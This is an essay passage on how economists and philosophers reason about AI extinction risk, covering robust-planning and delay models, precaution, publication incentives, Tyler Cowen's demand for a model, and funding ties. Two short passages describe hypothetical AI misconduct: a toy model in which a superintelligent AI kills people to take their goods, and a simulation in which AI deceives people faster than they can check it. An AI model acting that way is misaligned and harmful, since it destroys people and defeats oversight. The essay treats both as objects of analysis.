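People can also be cautious about either their own impact or how well the world goes. A donor who dislikes gambling may prefer funding bednets to funding AI safety, because the donation is much more likely to do some good. Greaves and MacAskill reply that caution about how well the world goes is a reason to prevent extinction, and that caring specially about one's own success is hard to reconcile with impartiality. The donor's reasoning doesn't apply to a government, since its decision on AI will make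 a difference either way.

### A planner who chooses whom to believe

The range from 0.1% to 8% might come from two experts, one who believes the low figure and one who believes the high figure. Mudekereza (2025) proves in *Robust Social Planning* that, under certain conditions, a planner who fears that all the experts' models are wrong adopts one expert's belief and never a mixture, even though blending their views would be the natural choice.

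In Mudekereza's model, the planner imagines an adversary who changes the probabilities to make her policy turn out badly, but who pays a penalty for moving them far from the belief she started with. With a single starting belief, a policy is worth

−λ × ln(average of e^(−welfare/λ)),

where a smaller λ means greater fear that the belief is wrong. The planner may keep any of the experts' beliefs, or any mixture of them, and picks whatever makes her best available policy most valuable.

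In the example, suppose λ is 20. If she believes the optimist's estimate of a 0.1% risk, using AI is worth about 97.2, even after allowing for the adversary. If she believes the risk is 8%, her best policy is to do without AI, which is worth 95.1. She therefore adopts the 0.1% estimate and uses AI. If λ is 15, using AI is worth only 91.3 even on the optimist's estimate, so she does without it whichever expert she believes. She is cautious in how far she doubts the belief she has chosen, but her way of choosing it favours the more optimistic estimate.

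This is a poor way to find out how dangerous AI is, because a forecast is no more likely to be true just because it makes a policy look attractive. The result is better read as a warning about combining fear of error with freedom to choose among beliefs. If the planner has to take both experts seriously, she stops because of the 8% estimate. Mudekereza also shows that adding every mixture of the experts' views would make no difference, since a mixture is never worse than the worst view in it.

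Blending becomes possible if people have different tastes and their ranges overlap. Suppose an economist thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 2%, and a specialist thinks it is between 1% and 8%. If the planner must respect any preference that both hold under all their beliefs, her own belief has to lie between 1% and 2%. Both figures are below the cutoff, so she uses AI if she has little fear that her belief is wrong. If λ is 20, however, using AI is worth at most about 82 to her, so she stops. If the ranges don't overlap, she has to adopt one person's beliefs and values.

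In a version of the model with overlapping ranges, people with narrower ranges get more weight, and someone who admits no doubt becomes a dictator. That is worrying for AI, where people on both sides are very confident and can't all be right. In February 2026 Mudekereza revised the paper and retitled it *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*. According to the new abstract, the impossibility arises "under several desiderata", so a planner can avoid it by giving up one of them.

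### Waiting to learn

All these rules treat the decision as final, but a planner may be able to wait and learn more. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examined this option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible.

In the example, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 8%, and a few years of research would reveal which. Using AI now gives an average welfare of 95.95. A planner who waits will use AI only if the risk turns out to be 0.1%, for a welfare of 99.9 before subtracting any loss from the delay, and will otherwise leave it off, for 95.1. Waiting therefore gives an average of 97.5, minus half the loss from delay, since that loss occurs only if AI is used. Waiting is better as long as the delay would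 reduce welfare by less than 3.1 points, which is nearly two-thirds of AI's full potential benefit.

A planner would have much less reason to wait if the harm were reversible, because society could start using AI at once, watch what happened and stop if the results were bad. It can do this with a chatbot that gives poor tax advice but not with a system that might kill everyone. This favours early adoption only where people can correct mistakes. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses and reported in August 2025 that his original code had missed some of the best plans. With the corrected code, a pause is best for some values of the inputs.

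*AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, warns that work like Acemoglu and Lensman's could be used to advance a policy agenda chosen in advance. But the argument from learning doesn't always favour regulation. In the example, if research could never reveal the risk, waiting would gain nothing and the planner should use AI immediately.

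Learning may also be slow. Suppose a planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 8%, launches a system and survives. The planner should lower the probability of the 8% figure only from 50% to about 48%, because survival was likely in either case. As with Weitzman's rare disasters, a good record is weak evidence about an extreme risk. Useful evidence would have to come from safety tests, near misses, or a better understanding of how the systems work.

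### When precaution makes sense

Philosophical arguments for precaution can apply even when there is nothing to learn. Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, defends worst-case reasoning when three conditions hold. People have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and taking the risk could lead to an outcome they cannot accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic, so being able to imagine a disaster is not enough reason to give up a technology.

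An economist who sets γ at 2 or more would recognise the condition about gains, because it describes bounded utility. Someone who assumes logarithmic utility would say the condition fails, as would anyone who expects AI to cure diseases that are now fatal. The disagreement over precaution is therefore partly the familiar disagreement about the value of greater wealth and longer lives.

The cautious choice must also guarantee an acceptable outcome. It does for a longtermist who expects humanity to become safe without AI, but not for Bostrom's heart patient, since refusing the operation also leads to death. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument requires less, because even a patient who will eventually need a dangerous operation may do well to wait for test results.

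## How each profession chooses its questions and methods

An economist has no past cases of human extinction to study, and evidence from past cases matters a great deal in economics journals. A philosopher can begin with an imagined case and a clear argument. These habits affect which questions each profession asks, long before anyone calculates a risk cutoff.

### What economics rewards

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) blame economists' neglect of the far future on a preference for "hardness", an idea they take from the economist George Akerlof. Hard research uses equations instead of words, statistics instead of interviews, and tests of cause and effect instead of description. The Noys, both economists, sort almost all academic work in their field into three kinds. Theorists prove general results about simplified worlds. Empirical economists estimate how one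 change, such as smaller classes, affects one outcome. A third group models a particular market or system and fills in the numbers from data. A study that combined expert forecasts, the history of arms control and a little theory might be a good way to learn about AI risk, but it wouldn't fit any of the three.

Publishing in one of five leading economics journals improves an economist's chance of a permanent post more than any other achievement, so young economists have little reason to write books or to publish with scientists in *Nature*.

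The Noys' clearest example is climate change. Nordhaus's model sets the damage to the world economy at 0.236% of output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, which is about 2% of output at 3°C and 24% at 10°C. Weitzman thought nobody knew what such extreme warming would do, but the formula gives a single figure for it, with no allowance for collapse. The Noys blame this on the demand for simple equations and economists' reluctance to use expert forecasts where there are no data.

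Noy and Noy find the same pattern in work on AI. Economists have decades of data on earlier automation and none on superintelligence, so most of them write about jobs and wages. By 2022, some prominent economists had written papers that took an "intelligence explosion" seriously, but all the ones Noy and Noy listed were working papers or book chapters. Jones's model of growth and extinction has since appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a respected journal but not one of the top five in economics.

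Economists also prefer to infer values from what people do. For example, they use market returns to set discount rates and people's choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. But they cannot observe what people who never exist would have paid to exist. An economist who uses only observed values therefore gives future people whatever weight present people give them, perhaps without having decided that this is right.

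Growiec (2025) describes his own experience of these norms in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI*. Journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)*, which he wrote with Klaus Prettner, seven times without sending it to referees. When a journal finally sent it out, one referee complained that its probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that they have to be subjective, since nobody can collect data on earlier extinctions. He also suspects that editors dislike thinking about the subject. But this is one disappointed author's account, and journals reject most of what they receive. The paper's choice of units also made some of its cutoffs far too low. That would have been a fair reason to ask for changes, though the referees he quotes didn't raise it. A commenter said about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review,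 after many rejections.

Noy and Noy want economists to keep their hardness, because it makes them careful not to mistake correlation for cause and precise about how a mechanism works. Economic theorists have done well on the far future where mathematics is the right tool, as Ramsey did on saving. But the Noys think the profession applies its norms too rigidly, though they admit they are generalising broadly. Many economists seem to agree. In a survey by Peter Andre and Armin Falk, a majority wanted more research on important questions, even if the causal evidence were somewhat weaker. This shows dissatisfaction with the norms, but not that economists would study extinction if the norms changed.

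A reviewer suggested two other explanations. Economists may not have heard of longtermism, or may reject it, and they may follow the interests of governments and bodies such as the World Bank. Noy and Noy reply that most economists haven't heard of it but would probably be receptive, and that most would rather have a paper in a leading journal than a large grant. They offer no data for either claim. They acknowledge that interest from policymakers helped turn economists towards pandemics in 2020, but Covid-19 also produced a great deal of data, so that episode fits their own theory equally well. They don't discuss the simpler possibility that many economists think extinction is too unlikely to be worth their time.

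### An agenda is not an opinion

*AI Risks*, Duncan Weldon's column for the Clark Center Forum of 25 September 2026, shows how quickly economic commentary can return to its usual subjects. The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls prominent economists. Weldon begins with current and former Anthropic employees who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. By the second paragraph he turns to other risks that matter "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not", and then discusses overvalued shares and the roughly $800 billion that the largest computing companies look set to invest in 2026.

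Weldon's column belongs to a series called "On Global Markets", whose readers expect to hear about shares, so the column does not show that Weldon thinks extinction unlikely, let alone that the economists in the center's polls do. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, similarly summarises Jones's 2026 article without mentioning the catastrophic risks it also covers. The editor says he is picking out only some of the article's points, and he chooses those on growth and health.

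In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement calling for more research on AI's economic effects and for policies to make AI complement people. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, hundreds of economists signed the statement, which warns of large job losses. The Cato Institute's *AI must we act now* names Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Tyler Cowen among the signatories. Their signatures show that they think AI may become far more powerful within ten years, but don't show what they think about extinction. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones called catastrophic risk "a topic that we talk less about" but a very important one.

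### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen, who joined Parfit in arguing against discounting future welfare, has asked people who fear AI to meet his profession's standards. In April 2023 he wrote the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that it does and who put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen asked for a model in which people choose and recommend AIs that please them, so that AIs evolve to please people, at least for a while. The model would also let people give AIs incentives to behave well, as employers do with workers.

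A month later, on the podcast EconTalk, he said of some 20 years of discussion that "there isn't a single model done". *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* quotes him contrasting this with Covid-19 and climate change, where anyone can inspect the models and compare them with data. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk.

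Jones had already released a model, which jasoncrawford (2023) shared on the forum LessWrong on 26 April in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*. But Jones takes the probability of extinction as given and asks what a planner should do about it, whereas Cowen wanted a model of how extinction would happen.

*A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* uses a textbook market in which people trade goods they already own. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI that can kill the others before trading starts and take their goods. Suppose the AI owns goods worth 60 and everyone else owns goods worth 40. Trading leaves the AI with goods worth 60, while killing everyone leaves it with all 100. Since it always wants more, it never does better by letting people live.

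The blogger who built this model admits that it feels "almost like cheating". In the model, the AI kills everyone because it can do so without losing anything and has no reason to refrain. A commenter asked for a version with production, in which living people make things the AI wants. The AI might then spare them if it gained more from trading with them than from taking the resources they use.

The model is still useful for finding where people disagree. A critic can say that AI won't be able to kill everyone, that its makers will give it safer goals, or that it won't pursue goals so single-mindedly. The blogger thinks the first two are reasonable objections that call for strong safeguards and research on safe goals. The post also says that other people who fear AI had ignored Cowen because the argument seemed too obvious to need a model, a modeller could get any answer by choosing the assumptions,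 and Cowen didn't seem open to persuasion. The blogger then asks sceptics to produce their own models.

On LessWrong, one reply to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* doubted that anyone could build the kind of model he wanted and test it against data. Ten million years ago, no trend would have shown that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten those of ground sloths, which lived on another continent and could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight. This is a good reason not to expect a tested model of an unprecedented event, but a weaker reason not to write down one's assumptions.

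Another commenter thought a model could help with a narrower question, whether an AI that improves itself would do so explosively. In the video game *Factorio*, mining machines supply the materials to build more of them, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into software, can also produce slightly better versions of itself, but nobody expects compilers to improve explosively. AI could resemble either case, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. Economists are well equipped to study this, and they now have more data. Jones reports in a 2026 article (translated by 冷眸) that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every five to seven months, and perhaps every four months since late 2024. These data measure the speed of progress, not whether powerful AI would harm anyone.

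A third reader built a simulation in which AI at first becomes better aligned with people's wishes, then much worse once it can deceive people faster than they can check it. Cowen reportedly agreed that the simulation was cool but not evidence. He was right, and the same could be said of most formal models of AI catastrophe. They show what follows from their assumptions, but the result can count as a forecast only if data support those assumptions.

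The lack of a tested model doesn't make AI safe, however. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses Cowen of concluding that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. If nobody can predict AI, that undermines confident optimism as well as Hendrycks's 80% estimate.

By September 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI for predictions that others could base investments on. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he had received from people concerned about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some of it had paid off well. That advice is consistent with their fears, since they expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes very dangerous. They couldn't profit from a bet on extinction itself, because nobody would be alive to collect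 the winnings.

### What philosophy rewards

Philosophers often test principles with extreme thought experiments, such as Parfit's two wars. A good one works like a controlled experiment. In Greaves and colleagues' torture example, nothing else depends on the choice, so anyone who would save the one person instead of the two must be giving weight to time itself. Applying the answer to the real world is risky because other things do depend on the choice there. Parfit could stipulate that a war kills 99% of humanity and not 100%, but a government can't know so precisely what it is preventing. In *David Thorstad*, an interview for their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert observe that answers to questions like Parfit's now influence how people spend billions of dollars and thousands of careers.

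Philosophers also tend to work out what a principle implies, even when the implications are extreme. If plausible premises imply something shocking, one philosopher can write a paper accepting the conclusion and another can write one using it to reject a premise. Philosophers have been doing both with the Repugnant Conclusion for forty years. This is a useful way to find flaws in a principle, but it may also favour extreme claims. A paper arguing that the far future matters more than anything else will probably attract more attention than one arguing that it matters somewhat more than we thought. That is only a guess, based on even less evidence than Noy and Noy have about economics.

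Thorstad's main complaint in the interview is about evidence. He admires effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for its work on poverty and health, where it insisted on good evidence. He thinks its turn towards longtermism replaced that work with speculation about digital minds, self-replicating space probes and machinery built around stars to capture their energy. His complaint resembles what the referee told Growiec, so economists aren't the only ones who demand evidence. His objection is strong against basing a decision on 10²⁷ future people, but much weaker against the claim that AI poses some serious risk.

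A few institutions have also produced much of the longtermist literature. Greaves, MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom and Mogensen all worked at Oxford, where Thorstad and Trammell were colleagues at the Global Priorities Institute. Much of the money comes from the same sources. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, though most of the movement's funding in 2022 still went to global health and well-being. People who share employers and funders are more likely to start from the same assumptions and overlook the same mistakes.

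But funding doesn't always produce agreement. Thorstad took his job at the institute in 2020, when universities were withdrawing offers because of the pandemic, and his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He became one of its best-known critics. Pierson and Gibert, who gave him a long and friendly interview, disclose that effective altruists helped fund their podcast and research. These cases show that the funders tolerate some dissent, but not how many philosophers avoided the subject because they didn't believe in it.

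Thorstad also says that philanthropic money and media attention have drawn AI ethics towards the risk of extinction and away from nearer problems such as fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson responds that work on other AI risks seems to have plenty of support, and mentions the number of AI ethics jobs that aren't explicitly about extinction. Counting jobs and grants over time would be a better test than either person's impression.

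In a December 2022 talk quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), Cowen wondered why effective altruists had come to combine fears about AI with work against malaria. Thorstad traces this partly to Bostrom and others who came from transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, and brought its interest in space and future technology with them. Thorstad also calls the argument from the size of the future "a decent argument" whatever its history.

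### People who work in both fields

Economists and philosophers have worked together on these questions for decades. Parfit and Cowen published an article on discounting in 1992. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit analysis to dangers such as asteroids and bioterrorism. The Global Priorities Institute later employed people from both fields and offered scholarships and conferences to doctoral students in economics. Noy and Noy doubted that the outreach to students would work, because research on longtermism could hurt a student's chances of an academic job. They suggested persuading the senior economists who edit journals and influence hiring.

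Later events partly support that advice. In 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American network of economists, produced a volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which includes Jones's chapter on safety spending. Jones is a senior professor, so he can spend time on a book chapter that would do little for a younger economist's career. In the chapter, he thanks Ord, Trammell and Maya Eden, who have all written about longtermism. The exchange goes both ways, since Houlden was writing for effective altruists when he extended Jones's earlier model.

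People who know both literatures often reach mixed verdicts. Cowen rejects pure time preference but isn't convinced that AI will destroy humanity. In Jones's model, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction can be optimal, yet he also argues for spending heavily on safety. Aschenbrenner built a growth model in which faster growth can make humanity safer. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI benefits more than safe AI from extra researchers and computing power, which would make slower growth safer. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner later rejected both shutting AI down and simply going ahead, and proposed a crash programme to align AI, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. These are only a few people, and those with simpler views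 have less reason to learn a second field.

### Money and motives

Jones now has a financial interest in AI. According to the author note in 冷眸's translation of his Summer 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Anthropic contacted him about a job when the article was already in proofs, and from 30 June 2026 he would be on leave from Stanford and the NBER as a paid employee of Anthropic. His main papers on existential risk came out before then, and some of their conclusions would be awkward for an AI company. In one model, the best policy is never to use AI if the annual risk of extinction is 2%. Readers may reasonably look harder at what he writes from now on, but checking the equations is a better test than checking his employer, because if his spending model counts only one year of a ten-year cost, that is a mistake regardless of who employs him.

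AI companies also do their own economic research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* draws on a technical report with Anton Korinek as first author. In 2022, Noy and Noy described him as one of the most prolific economists working on AI. Few economists study transformative AI, so even a handful of such ties to AI companies can make independent experts harder to find.

The companies' warnings about extinction may serve their interests as well. Weldon notes that cynics see a reason for AI companies to talk up their technology's power before selling shares to the public. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause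 extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to raise their share price, but much weaker evidence that the danger is real, since people can sincerely hold a mistaken belief for years.

The risk of extinction could be tiny even if Noy and Noy are right about why economists seldom study it, and it could be large even if philanthropic money explains why so many philosophers do. But incentives affect how much we can infer from silence or agreement. If journals would reject papers on extinction, the lack of such papers is weak evidence of what economists believe. If funders mostly hire people who already worry about AI, agreement among those people is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

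The evidence about these incentives comes mainly from one essay, a few personal accounts and a survey of economists about their own field. A better study might compare what economists write before and after they get permanent posts, or what philosophers conclude under different funders.
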